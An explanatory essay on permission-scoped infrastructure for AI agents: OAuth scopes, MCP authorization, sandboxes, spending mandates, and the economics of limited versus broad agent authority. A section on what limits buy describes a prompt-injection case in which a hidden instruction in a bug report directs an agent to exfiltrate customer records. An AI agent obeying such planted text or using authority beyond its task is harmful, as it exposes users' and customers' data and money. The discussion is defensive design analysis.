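# Permission-scoped infrastructure for AI agents and the competitiveness of bounded delegation

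## What bounded delegation is and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a goal by taking actions through software tools, choosing the steps itself. For example, it can book a flight rather than just recommend one, as a chatbot would. To act, an agent needs authority, meaning access to particular accounts, files and money, and whoever deploys it has to decide how much to grant. Under open-ended autonomy, the agent holds broad standing authority with few enforced limits. Under bounded delegation, it acts on its own within enforced limits on what it may access, for how long, and how much it may spend. Many real arrangements fall between the two.

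Limits on an agent reduce the harm it can do, but they can also slow it down or stop it from finishing a job. A firm that limits its agents may therefore fall behind a rival that does not. The size of this disadvantage depends largely on the software around the agent, which checks its credentials, filters its requests, caps its spending and confines the programs it runs.

### Tools, tokens and scopes

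The language models behind most current agents produce text. They act by writing requests, called tool calls, that outside programs carry out. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a model names a weather tool, supplies the location "New York" and receives the temperature and conditions. A request to delete a file or pay a supplier has much the same form.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A firm can set up an MCP server for its calendar or its code, and any agent software that follows the standard can then list the server's tools and call them. Anthropic, the AI company that created the protocol, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads of its developer kits had passed 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. An agent can call tools without a person choosing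 each one. Developers are supposed to let a person refuse any call, but they have to build this into each application because MCP cannot enforce consent by itself.

Many tools require an account, so an agent needs a way to access it. Ordinary web programs had the same problem earlier. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she shares her password, the service can reach everything in the account, and she can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it. OAuth is the web standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a digital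 credential that the service presents with each request to show what it may do. The token has a limited lifetime and carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read photos". MCP uses OAuth for agents, although the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional.

The principle behind such limits, least privilege, is older than the web. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *least privilege* as restricting the access of users, and of programs acting for them, to the minimum their assigned tasks require. An agent that holds or uses more authority than its task needs is over-privileged. A related principle concerns the default, the setting that applies when a user or developer chooses nothing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argued that the default should be no access, with the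 system identifying the conditions that permit it. The alternative is to list everything a program must not do, and any omission from that list allows unauthorized access.

### How much an agent may do, and how often it must ask

How much authority an agent has and how often it stops to ask for permission are separate settings, so an agent that asks often can look tightly controlled even when it has broad authority. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides for programming students, reduces these settings to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask?

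A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files and network addresses a running program can reach. The operating system enforces these restrictions, so they hold even when the agent is wrong about what a command will do. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. The combinations below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, except for the row on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which comes from the UT Austin slides.

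| Arrangement | What the agent can touch | When it stops to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only, prompts off | Reads files, changes nothing | Never |
| Codex, standard preset | Reads files; edits and runs commands in the project folder; no network | Before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Claude Code, default mode, sandbox off | Approved commands can reach whatever the user's account can | Before making changes |
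| Codex, full access, prompts off | No sandbox restrictions | Never |

A read-only agent can run for hours without asking for approval because none of the actions available to it require approval. An unsandboxed Claude Code session may interrupt its user dozens of times, and a single approved command can still delete files the user didn't intend to delete. Safety then depends on the user reading and understanding each prompt, which people do less carefully as the number of prompts grows.

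Approval prompts can also widen an agent's authority. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes grants from approvals. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, while an approval is an explicit confirmation that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, 2026). A user who chooses the second option to save time reduces how often the agent asks and also expands what it may do.

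### One task under three arrangements

Suppose a developer at a small online shop learns that the checkout program sometimes sells the last item in stock to two customers at once. The developer asks an agent to find the bug, fix it, and test the fix under heavy traffic on a rented cloud server. The job might take a hundred tool calls. The agent has to read the bug report, search and edit the code, download a testing program, save the fix to the company's code repository, rent the server, and run the test.

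If the developer must approve every step, the agent proposes each call and waits. A developer who reads carefully will catch some bad steps. But they have to stay at the desk, and the job can go only as fast as they answer a hundred requests, most of them to open files.

Broad standing access removes the waiting. The developer gives the agent the password to the code store, an open network connection and the company's card number, and leaves it to work unattended. Only the model's judgement then keeps the agent from opening the customer records or renting forty servers. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discuss a similar case, where a user pastes card details into an agent's instructions and tells it to keep to a budget. The budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and resists attack. They propose authorising the agent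 to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit for the user.

With limits set in advance, the developer also goes to lunch, but four mechanisms stand between the agent and the rest of the company.

The code store issues a scoped access token that lets the agent read and write in the checkout project and expires that evening. If the agent tries to use the token to open the customer records, the store rejects the request. Tool authorization governs which calls the agent may make and what those calls may contain. For example, the agent may propose a change to the checkout program but may not publish it to the live shop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also allows a server to tailor its list of tools to the token's scopes, so it can leave the tool for deleting a project off the agent's list.

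The agent does the editing and testing inside a sandbox. It can write to the project folder, and it can reach the site that supplies the testing program because the developer put that address on an allowed list. The same boundary applies to every program the agent starts, as OpenAI describes for Codex, so the downloaded testing program can't access anything the agent can't.

A spending limit covers the server purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents, sets such limits through mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user allows an agent to buy and on what conditions. Before the agent has chosen a server, an open mandate would hold the developer's conditions: one server, for one afternoon, for at most 20 dollars. Once the agent has picked a server, it needs a closed mandate, which the protocol's *Glossary* defines as one bound to a particular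 action. The open mandate's conditions determine whether the closed mandate is valid.

### What the limits buy

Now suppose the bug report came from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to copy the customer records to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material an agent reads while working. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses it to make an agent drain its user's bank account.

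An agent with broad access that follows the instruction can do anything the developer could do. The bounded agent may be just as likely to follow it, but its token does not give access to the customer records, its sandbox blocks connections to the stranger's address, and its mandate limits spending to 20 dollars. The attacker can still ruin the repair, waste the 20 dollars and perhaps leak the checkout code through an allowed address. The limits cap the harm at the same level whether it comes from an attack or from the model's own mistake.

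How low it is depends on whether the software enforces each limit as the developer intended. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. If the system turns that into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still let the summary go to someone else. They also describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two helpers, each with its own one-item limit. Both helpers obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Rules that match the wording of a command are weaker still. According to the UT Austin slides, a rule against the standard Unix command for deleting whole folders will not stop a script that deletes the same files.

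### What the limits cost

Bounded delegation requires someone to write the limits before the work starts. The developer in the example must choose scopes, list network addresses and fix a price, which may take longer than the job itself takes the agent. Least privilege is especially awkward here because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, an agent's plan is often incomplete when permissions are granted. The agent may discover what it needs only after looking around, and two plans that reach the same goal can require different permissions. The developer cannot know which testing program the agent will choose, and so cannot be sure which address to allow.

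Even people who know the subject well limit how much of this work they do. The UT Austin slides show the settings on the instructor's own laptop, with a warning to students not to copy them. The settings block about twenty well-known destructive actions and approve every other command automatically. The instructor relies on saved copies of the work and on reviewing changes to handle other mistakes. This single example is weak evidence about users in general, but it shows an expert judging broad access acceptable when other safeguards are in place.

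Limits that are too tight cause interruptions. If the cheapest suitable server costs 26 dollars, the agent has to come back and ask. When a token lacks a scope, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server should refuse the call and name the missing permission. The agent's software can then request a token with broader permissions, usually with the user's consent. According to the MCP documentation, badly configured scopes may require frequent user interaction, and servers should name all the missing scopes together, since revealing them one at a time forces several rounds of authorization for a single operation. Applications that handle this poorly make the interruptions worse. In a forum bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add one permission.

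Part of the delay comes from waiting for people to answer. A developer can replace the human approver with an automatic permission check, in which a model allows or blocks an agent's action, but OpenAI notes that Codex's version makes extra model calls, which can add to the customer's usage. If the check times out, the action does not run.

Some tasks fail because of the limits. Codex keeps the network off by default, and the UT Austin slides warn students that software installations will not work until they turn it on. In the shop, an agent without the right address on its list could repair the code but not test it. If the other setting lets the agent ask for the missing permission, it will interrupt the developer to ask; otherwise it will do what it can and leave the job unfinished. Wider limits avoid both outcomes but increase the maximum harm an agent could do.

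### Changing the surroundings of the agent

Developers can also try to make the agent itself more trustworthy by training it to follow instructions faithfully and resist attacks. Chan and colleagues call such measures system-level interventions. They contrast them with agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that are designed to shape how agents interact with their surroundings and affect them. They compare system-level interventions to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that make roads safer whoever is driving. They regard the two approaches as complementary in many cases. Agent infrastructure covers more than permissions, since it also includes identity records for agents, channels for reporting incidents and ways of undoing an agent's actions.

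Infrastructure can reduce the work of bounded delegation because one party can do the preparation for many. OpenAI describes running its own coding agents under rules that administrators set centrally and individual users cannot override, so engineers do not have to write a policy for every repair. The agents can do routine work inside the sandbox without interruption and reach known network addresses, but unfamiliar addresses require approval. OpenAI sells Codex, and its account gives no figures for delayed or failed tasks, so it is better evidence that a large developer works this way than that the arrangement adds little burden.

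The mechanisms also differ in how many parties must cooperate. A developer can sandbox an agent alone. A narrow token is possible only if the code store offers narrow scopes, and a mandate is useful only if the seller or the payment provider checks it. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that tools for reviewing and reversing an agent's actions help immediately, even if few people use them, while identity records for agents are of little use until other parties recognise them.

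Some writers expect autonomous systems to outcompete those that wait for people. That expectation counts against bounded delegation unless infrastructure can make limited authority the easy and usual choice, so that competition does not favour open-ended autonomy. The shop's developer would then need no more effort to set up a narrow token, a confined workspace and a 20-dollar mandate than to paste in a password and a card number, and would get the tested repair about as soon.

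## The economic case for open-ended agents, and where infrastructure could change it

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that competition favours AI systems that act for themselves. The essay responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and make recommendations while people approve and carry out every action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, but the user drives.

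Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining step comes to dominate the total time. Gwern imagines a share-trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the software becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, a limit that a rival without an overseer doesn't face.

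People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to check for blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the software but still added a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

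Suppose that in the shop's checkout repair, the agent's own work takes 50 minutes, and the developer answers each of a hundred requests in 30 seconds, adding another 50. An agent ten times as fast would shorten the job only from 100 minutes to 55. With limits set in advance and three requests instead of a hundred, the original agent would finish in 51.5 minutes, compared with 50 with broad access. Gwern's point about speed is therefore a strong argument against step-by-step approval, but a weak one against limits that software enforces by itself. However, the remaining interruptions matter more as agents get faster, because three requests add 3% to the original agent's time but 30% to the faster agent's.

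Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to consult outside software. But most of the actions Gwern lists happen inside the model or during its training, and a sandboxed agent can still take them. The sandbox's limits matter mainly when the agent learns by experimenting on the outside world.

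Gwern also argues that an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to act, though this depends on the agent learning when actions are unhelpful. One could extend the argument to permissions, since an agent with wide authority can leave most of it unused. But extra authority adds risk even when the agent rarely needs it, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can use permissions the agent would have left alone.

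Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain and buyers to prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". This comparison leaves out agents that act autonomously within enforced limits.

### A growth model of two extremes

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, put numbers on a similar contrast for RAND, a US policy research organisation. The report models two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents work at least as well as people, and firms can create more agents by buying computing hardware. The two economies produce goods and services as follows:

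Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Omega (ω) is the number of human workers whose output one agent can match, which Sytsma varied from 1 to 10. Technology improves through research. In Tool World, people do all the research with AI assistance, while in Agent World, agents also work as researchers.

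Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was smaller, at 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with explosive growth raised the average. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was about 3.6 times Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, those in which agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

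These results suggest how much agents could be worth if developers had solved the problems of safety and control, as Sytsma assumes. Agents in the model therefore cause no losses for limits to prevent. Some of the gap follows from the model's design, because only Tool World depends on a slowly growing human population. The gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing hardware can support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and varied it a thousandfold.

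Sytsma notes that the two worlds are extremes and that reality will probably fall between them. Bounded delegation would be much closer to Agent World, since bounded agents do work that people would otherwise do. In the model, limits would reduce ω, the output of each agent. Suppose there is one agent for every human worker, each agent does the work of two people, and limits cut its output by a tenth. With capital and technology held constant, the limits would reduce total output by about 4%, while removing the agents would reduce it by about 51%. Sytsma did not run this case. The loss could be larger in research, where slower progress accumulates from year to year. Agents' productivity in research was among the strongest influences on the growth gap.

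Sytsma also finds that economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those in which agents made up over 90% grew far faster. This is not evidence against bounded delegation, because the comparison measures how many researchers are agents and does not measure what each agent may do. A laboratory could staff its research almost entirely with agents and still run every one of them in a sandbox.

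The report also estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify giving up the extra growth, depending on how averse society is to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative involves a risk of catastrophe. A society that could get most of Agent World's output from bounded agents would give up less growth.

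### The cost of limits on one task

A firm choosing between limited and broad authority can compare the cost of each for a single task:

cost per task = setup + interruptions + value lost to missing permissions + (share of losses the user bears × expected loss)

The expected loss is the chance of something going wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. The user is the person or firm that deploys the agent, but other people may bear part of the damage. If the shop's agent leaks customer records, for example, the customers may suffer more than the shop.

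The figures in this example are invented. An administrator spends $300 writing a policy that covers 1,000 tasks, or $0.30 per task. Each task interrupts an employee three times, and each interruption takes half a minute at a wage of $30 an hour, which adds $0.75 per task. Missing permissions cause 2% of tasks to fail, and each task is worth $20, so the average loss is $0.40 per task. One task in a thousand goes badly wrong, causing $5,000 of damage with broad access or $500 with limited access, so the expected loss per task is $5.00 or $0.50.

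| Cost per task (invented figures) | Limited authority | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $0.30 | $0 |
| Interruptions | $0.75 | $0 |
| Value lost to missing permissions | $0.40 | $0 |
| Expected loss, whoever bears it | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| **Total if the user bears all losses** | **$1.95** | **$5.00** |
| **Total if the user bears a fifth of losses** | **$1.55** | **$1.00** |

Limiting an agent's access is cheaper for a user who bears all the losses, but more expensive for one who bears only a fifth of them. In the second case, a firm that chooses broad access saves $0.55 per task but raises the total cost to everyone from $1.95 to $5.00. Competition rewards this choice because the firm's rivals also compare only the costs they bear themselves.

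The break-even point is the share at which the two totals are equal. Limits add $1.45 in costs from setup, interruptions and failed tasks, and reduce the expected loss by $4.50. Dividing $1.45 by $4.50 gives a break-even share of about 32%.

Two changes could make limits the cheaper choice for a user who bears a fifth of losses. Better infrastructure could cut the cost of limits from $1.45 to below $0.90, for example through ready-made policies, fewer prompts and permissions that fit the work more closely. Liability rules or insurance could instead raise the user's share of losses above 32%. The two can also be combined, since reducing the cost of limits lowers the share the user must bear before limits become the cheaper choice.

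Setup costs matter most for small jobs. If an employee spent ten minutes writing limits for a single task, the setup would cost $5.00, more than the limits could save. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, describes the same problem when one agent hands work to another: the overhead of negotiating, writing a contract and checking the result can exceed the value of the task. It suggests that short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the full procedure. A prewritten default policy also avoids this cost, because applying it to another task adds almost no setup.

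### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Permissions are even harder to set in advance for long, exploratory jobs. A researcher looking for the cause of a disease cannot list every database the agent will need. Tomašev and colleagues say fixed plans are not enough for long or uncertain tasks. They expect agents to exceed their budgets often, since precise estimates are difficult in complex environments. If missing permissions caused 20% of the $20 tasks to fail instead of 2%, the average cost of those failures would rise from $0.40 to $4.00 per task. Limited authority would then cost $5.55 per task in total, and broad access would be cheaper even for a user who bore every loss.

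Tomašev and colleagues propose matching permissions to the stakes and adjusting them as the work proceeds. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine actions that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes actions, it would receive permission only when needed and until the task ends, sometimes after human approval. Agents with good records would face fewer restrictions, and a sudden fall in an agent's reputation would cancel its active credentials.

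This approach limits what the agent can affect but leaves it free to choose its methods. The researcher's agent could read a copy of the data and run any analysis inside a sandbox, but would need permission to contact patients or alter the original records. This would suit much exploratory work, because such work mostly involves reading, computing and testing. It would help less when exploration has lasting effects, as in experiments on a live power grid, because the agent would often have to stop for approval and Gwern's objection to human delay would apply again. Tomašev and colleagues did not test their proposal, so they did not measure how many failed tasks flexible permissions would prevent.

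### Who pays when an agent does damage

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain why firms may bear too little of the damage their agents do. They model an economy in which automating a task keeps getting cheaper while verifying the result still depends on people. Verification costs more when experts are expensive or inexperienced, and when mistakes take longer to appear. A bad corporate strategy, for example, may take years to fail, while a test can expose faulty code in seconds. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms can profit by automating them anyway.

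In the model, each firm considers only the fraction of the harm it will have to pay for when deciding how much to spend on verification. A firm that pays for less than the full harm checks too little, and as the fraction approaches zero it stops checking. This fraction plays the same role as the user's share of losses in the cost comparison. Catalini and colleagues add that buyers often cannot tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, so the cheaper unchecked work can displace the better checked work.

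This argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of the share that firms bear today. It also concerns verification rather than permissions, although limiting an agent's permissions can reduce how much verification is needed. If the shop's agent cannot send email or publish to the live site, nobody has to check what it sent or published.

Catalini and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was not careless. Either could make firms willing to spend more on verification, and the same incentive would favour limits on what agents can do. Card networks did something similar when they made businesses without safer payment technology bear more of the cost of fraud.

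Insurance encourages users to limit an agent's authority only if the premium reflects the risk. If an insurer covered all losses for the same premium regardless of the agent's authority, limits would cost the user $1.45 per task and save nothing. If the premium matched the expected loss, it would be $5.00 for broad access and $0.50 with limits, and the user would have the same incentive to set limits as someone who bore every loss directly.

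To set such prices, insurers need to know how often agents fail and what happens when they do. Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. They also suggest requiring financial guarantees for commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy, in proportion to the harm the agents could do. This would make bounded agents cheaper to deploy. But they warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of very advanced systems, so insurance may fail where the possible losses are largest.

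The law on AI agents is also unsettled. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or control. The law usually holds an employer or client liable for what someone does on their behalf only if the act was within the authority they had granted (actual authority) or the authority others could reasonably believe they had granted (apparent authority).

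If courts applied these rules to AI agents, clear limits could protect the user. A seller that could see a $20 spending limit would have trouble arguing that a $2,000 order was authorised. A limit hidden in the user's settings would offer less protection, since the seller could not have known about it. Some of this protection would move losses to the seller, giving it a reason to check the limit before accepting the order. Better controls could also increase users' liability, because users would find it harder to claim that the damage was beyond their control. Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing rules will be enough, partly because it is unclear how reliably users will be able to control agents with very general instructions.

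### Safer tasks, but more of them

Inexpensive limits on agents could increase the total damage by encouraging people to delegate more. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use so much more of it that total consumption rises. In Sytsma's growth model, a version of this occurs when cheaper computing leads firms to run many more agents. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, total harm from unverified work also grows with the amount of work agents do.

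Under the invented figures, limits cut the expected loss per task by 90%, so total losses would rise only if users delegated more than ten times as many tasks, which is possible for a technology that is spreading quickly. The threshold would be lower if users felt safe enough to delegate riskier work. If the expected loss with limits averaged $2.00 rather than $0.50, two and a half times as many tasks would cancel the benefit.

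Users may also become less careful, a concern Chan and colleagues raise about systems that reverse an agent's actions. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users to stay attentive, while whoever runs the reversal system bears the cost. They suggest making such protection depend on insurance premiums or on users paying part of each loss. The same terms could apply to sandboxes and spending limits, so that each additional task still costs the user something.

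Insurance terms would discourage careless delegation but would not limit the total amount of delegation. Catalini and colleagues propose a separate ceiling on unverified harm across all deployed agents, so that firms could run more agents only as verification and alignment improved. They do not say who would measure the total or how, and a single firm would struggle to do so. The rebound objection therefore weakens the claim that limits on individual tasks are enough to control overall risk. But it gives users little reason to prefer broad access, because the same amount of delegated work would do more damage without those limits.

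### What competition rewards

Competition also affects which agents developers build. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to its buyer can depend on which agents other people have bought. One type may work better with others of its kind, as telephones become more useful when more people own them. Another may do well by exploiting agents of the first type. The value of limiting an agent could also depend on what others do. If many sellers accepted only agents that carried a verifiable mandate, a bounded agent could shop in more places than an unbounded one, but if few sellers checked, an agent with fewer limits might win by acting faster.

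Hadfield and Koh describe a related danger in bargaining. People who can choose their agents' preferences may each choose a tougher negotiator, causing deals to fail and leaving everyone worse off. They treat the effect of competition on agent design as an open question. The research they cite on how firms choose algorithms is about pricing, so it does not show whether markets favour broad or narrow authority.

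Developers may also have reasons not to offer limits that users want. Chan and colleagues compare AI companies with social media companies, which have not given users detailed control over how much sensational content they see, perhaps because such control would reduce advertising revenue. An AI company that earned money from purchases or advertisements might hesitate to let users restrict what their agents buy or view. Limits would then stay inconvenient even if they cost little to build.

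Limits that need other organisations' support, such as mandates, may also spread slowly. Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to spread more easily when its creators already have large networks. Google, for example, recruited large companies as partners when it introduced a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other. Smaller developers may fail to compete even if their designs are better, and dominant firms may gain by making their systems incompatible with their rivals' systems.

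Meanwhile, a firm can use limits that don't require anyone else's cooperation, such as sandboxes. Experience with these limits may make shared standards easier to adopt later.

Early choices may be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which computer networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. The protocol does not check whether this information is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally made it unavailable around the world. Networks have been slow to adopt a version of the protocol that can verify the information. If online services are designed for agents with broad credentials, a firm that later wants narrower ones may find that few services support them.

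## Scoped credentials and tool authorization in published specifications

A firm can give its agents narrow credentials only if the services they use issue and check them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes how an agent and a service with no earlier contact can arrange this. Its 28 July 2026 revision mostly clarifies how established OAuth practice applies to agents, as Tabata explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026).

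### One authorized tool call

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant has never contacted the file store and has no credentials for it. In MCP's terms, the assistant is the client and the file store is the MCP server. A third program, the authorization server, signs users in and issues access tokens. It may belong to the file store's operator or to another organisation that the file store trusts.

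1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses it and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The refusal should also name the scopes the request needs, such as "files:read". The assistant then looks up the authorization server's sign-in address and the features it supports.
2. The assistant identifies itself by giving a web address. Its developer has published a short document there with the assistant's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send replies. The authorization server fetches the document and checks it against the request.
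3. The assistant opens a browser page where the user signs in, sees the assistant's name and approves access. The request states which scopes the assistant wants and which MCP server it will use the token on.
4. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. To prove that it started the process, the assistant reveals a secret whose scrambled form it sent with the sign-in request. A thief who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret.
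5. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached. The file store checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this file store, and that it carries the right scope. It then returns the presentation.
6. If the assistant later tries to change a file, the file store refuses again and names "files:write". The assistant can send the user back to the authorization server to approve the additional scope.

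The July revision added a check against a malicious authorization server that tries to obtain codes or tokens issued by a legitimate one. If the reply names the server that sent it, the client must confirm that the name matches the server it chose.

The user approves access once, and the agent may still rely on that approval hundreds of calls later. Dissanayaka points out that a valid grant doesn't show that the agent should have sought the access. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to open a different file, the file store will accept the token as long as the scope covers that file.

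### Compulsory and optional rules

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. Most rules about which services a token works for are requirements. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different service. A server that needs data from another service "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client" and has to obtain a separate one. These rules stop a compromised calendar service from using its customers' tokens to open their files on another service.

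In the Model Context Protocol, the limits on what a token allows and how long it lasts are only recommendations. Clients "SHOULD follow the principle of least privilege by requesting only the scopes necessary", and authorization servers "SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens". A service could therefore meet every requirement while offering one scope for the whole account and tokens that last for months.

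| Party | Must do, if it uses MCP authorization | Should do |
|---|---|---|
| Service (MCP server) | Publish the authorization servers it trusts; reject tokens issued for other services | Name the scopes each request needs |
| Authorization server | Follow OAuth 2.1; check the addresses to which it sends replies | Issue short-lived tokens; accept client documents |
| Agent software (client) | State which service the token is for; prove that it started the sign-in | Request only the scopes it needs |

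The service's developer also sets the default scopes. If the service's first refusal names no scopes, the client should request every scope on the service's published list. The specification intends this list to cover only basic functions, but a developer who lists every scope makes broad access the default for every agent that connects.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the agent directly, and the authorization specification says that these servers "SHOULD NOT follow this specification, and instead retrieve credentials from the environment". The credential is often a key that the user has saved in a settings file. The user sees no consent page, and the agent gets whatever authority the key carries. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may also have direct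 access to the user's system, which a sandbox can restrict but a scope cannot.

### Permissions that accumulate

A client can wait to request more authority until a task needs it, but early software handled this badly. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test at WunderGraph, a software company, using the example client from MCP's official developer kit. The client started with permission to read employee records. When it tried to update one, the server required "employees:write", and the kit requested that scope in place of "employees:read". The new token could write but not read, so the next read failed and the kit swapped the scopes back. This repeated in an endless loop, with the browser opening for approval each time.

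At the time, the specification expected servers to repeat the scopes a client already had whenever they asked for a new one. Soormally argued that a server should name only what the operation needs and leave the client to keep track of the rest. The July revision takes this approach. The client now requests the union of two sets:

new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal

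This ends the loop, but it lets authority accumulate. If the assistant reads a file on Monday, edits one on Tuesday and deletes one on Wednesday, it can end up with a token that allows all three actions. On Thursday it may need only to read, but it can still delete. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back. Short-lived tokens don't solve this, because an authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user.

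The user can refuse a larger request, the authorization server can grant less than the client requested, and the client can start a new authorization for each task. The last option works best for limiting an agent to one task, but it requires the user to go through another consent page each time.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured part of this problem. The study created 23,448 artificial jobs of two to eight operations, each within a single Google interface, and had a program acquire permissions one step at a time. When the program took the narrowest suitable permission at each step, it finished with the least authority the whole job required in 98.8–99.5% of cases. When it took the widest of the minimal permissions at each step, it exceeded that level in 5.5% of cases. Asking step by step therefore adds little unnecessary authority within one job, at least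 with Google's permissions. The study did not test agents that carry their permissions into the next job, where the union rule is most likely to leave them over-privileged.

### Who does the setup

Under the older method, someone registers each client with each service in advance. This still suits a firm connecting its own assistant to its own server, but it is impractical when any agent might need to connect to any service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) first addressed this with dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself automatically and the authorization server keeps a record of every client. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) marks dynamic registration as deprecated, with at least twelve months before removal.

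Its replacement is the client metadata document, the file the assistant's developer published in the file-store example. The developer writes it once, and any authorization server that supports the method can use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes a client and authorization server with no prior relationship as the most common case. The metadata document identifies a client but does not show that it is trustworthy. It also cannot by itself stop one program on a user's computer from impersonating another that receives replies at a local address, so authorization servers should display an extra warning.

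Users still have to approve each service separately. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* can remove this step by using the identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to their work accounts. An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which services. After an employee signs in, the identity provider checks this policy and issues a signed statement. According to the protocol's *Identity assertion*, this statement certifies that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client. The client exchanges the statement for an access token, and the employee never sees a consent page.

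In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an engineer at the finance company Ramp says its 2,000 employees were connected from their first login with "zero extra steps". This is a customer's statement in a seller's announcement, and it omits the administrator's work, but it is plausible for employees because the design removes their part of the process. Anthropic adds that companies can shorten token lifetimes without interrupting anyone, since the software renews access by itself. Shorter lifetimes mean that a departing employee's access ends sooner.

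The service has more to build. It must accept the new kind of token request, recognise the client in advance, and keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer, according to *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026), a guide from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. The service must also use the signed statement to determine the account or workspace, which users often choose on a consent page. WorkOS advises services to keep the old sign-in process too, because many customers can't use the new one. Anthropic has made the feature generally available to business customers, but Okta was the only identity provider it supported at launch. MCP describes such extensions as "opt-in and never active by default".

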